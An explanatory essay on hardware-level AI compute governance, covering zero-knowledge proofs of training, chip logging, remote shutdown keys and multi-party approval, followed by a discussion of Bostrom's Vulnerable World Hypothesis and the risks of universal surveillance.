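Zero-knowledge proofs of training could remove the need for trusted computers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes prototypes, including ZkAudit, that let a developer commit to its data and weights and later answer an auditor's questions about them. But according to the survey, proofs of training are substantially harder than proofs of a model's answers. Kaizen, one of the better-known systems, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a million steps one after another would take about 28 years.

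Researchers have demonstrated the fingerprints, reruns and data tests on small models, but they haven't demonstrated a chip log that resists a determined state, or the whole scheme on a frontier training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes inspecting chip logs with training transcripts as still requiring research and development. It gives the same rating, at least where a determined adversary owns the chips, to a more ambitious design that uses a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to record the training. Simpler versions could build on secure enclaves already on the market.

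### Chips that report or shut down

Shavit's chips only keep a log that inspectors collect in person, so a remote attacker gains little from the logging. If chips reported their activity over the internet, inspectors would not need to visit, but anyone who broke into the reporting system could learn where a country's AI chips are and when they are in use. Attestation would help show that the reports are genuine, but it would not keep them secret.

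A remote shutdown function would be a far more attractive target. If one key could stop every chip of a certain type, a thief or a hostile government could use it to disable hospitals, banks and laboratories at once. Nvidia made this argument against building kill switches into its chips in August 2025, citing the Clipper chip as a warning. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose them, since foreign customers won't want chips that the US government can turn off, but the security argument is sound.

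Designers could reduce the damage from a stolen key by limiting how many chips can be stopped each hour. Suppose a country has a million chips and the limit is 10,000. A stolen key would then disable 1% of the country's chips in the first hour, leaving time to respond. But stopping a dangerous training run on 50,000 chips would take five hours. Separate keys for each data centre would avoid this delay but would mean protecting many more keys.

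Governments could also require several parties to approve a large training run before it starts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no prototype of this and leaves open what should happen if one party doesn't answer. Override keys raise the same problem, but here the key holders would be governments. If silence blocked the run, any of them could halt a rival's research by not answering.

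### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

All these proposals monitor a limited number of companies and chips. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether some technologies might require monitoring the whole population.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, as might have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. Humanity keeps drawing balls and can't put any back. Bostrom hypothesises that if technology continues to develop, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In this condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from acting, no authority can reliably solve global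 problems, and a few among billions of people want destruction.

Suppose a new technique let any individual kill a million people, and one person in ten million would use it each year. Among eight billion people, that would mean 800 attacks a year. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss eight. Without policing, persuading 90% of would-be attackers to give up would still leave 80 attacks. Halting all research in the field might work, but only if every country complied. Bostrom therefore takes seriously a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for signs of an attack, and officers step in before it happens. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or that anyone should build this system now.

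The main objection is that whoever controlled such a system could use it against political opponents, who would find it very hard to organise resistance under constant watch. Intruders as well as police have already used wiretaps, but a wiretap scandal can bring down a government, and a government with universal surveillance could prevent the scandal. Bostrom accepts that such surveillance could help a despot, and that even building it for emergency use risks someone turning it on. His argument therefore depends on comparing the chance of a black ball with the chance of lasting tyranny, and nobody has good estimates of either. It is also much weaker if vaccines, better-secured software or other defences can make the technology survivable.

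Governments can still oversee a good deal of AI development without watching everyone, because training the strongest models takes large data centres that are hard to hide. Checking those sites would expose a few companies' secrets but not most people's private lives. This approach will become less effective as cheaper chips and better methods let smaller groups train dangerous models, and it doesn't cover models whose weights anyone can already download.
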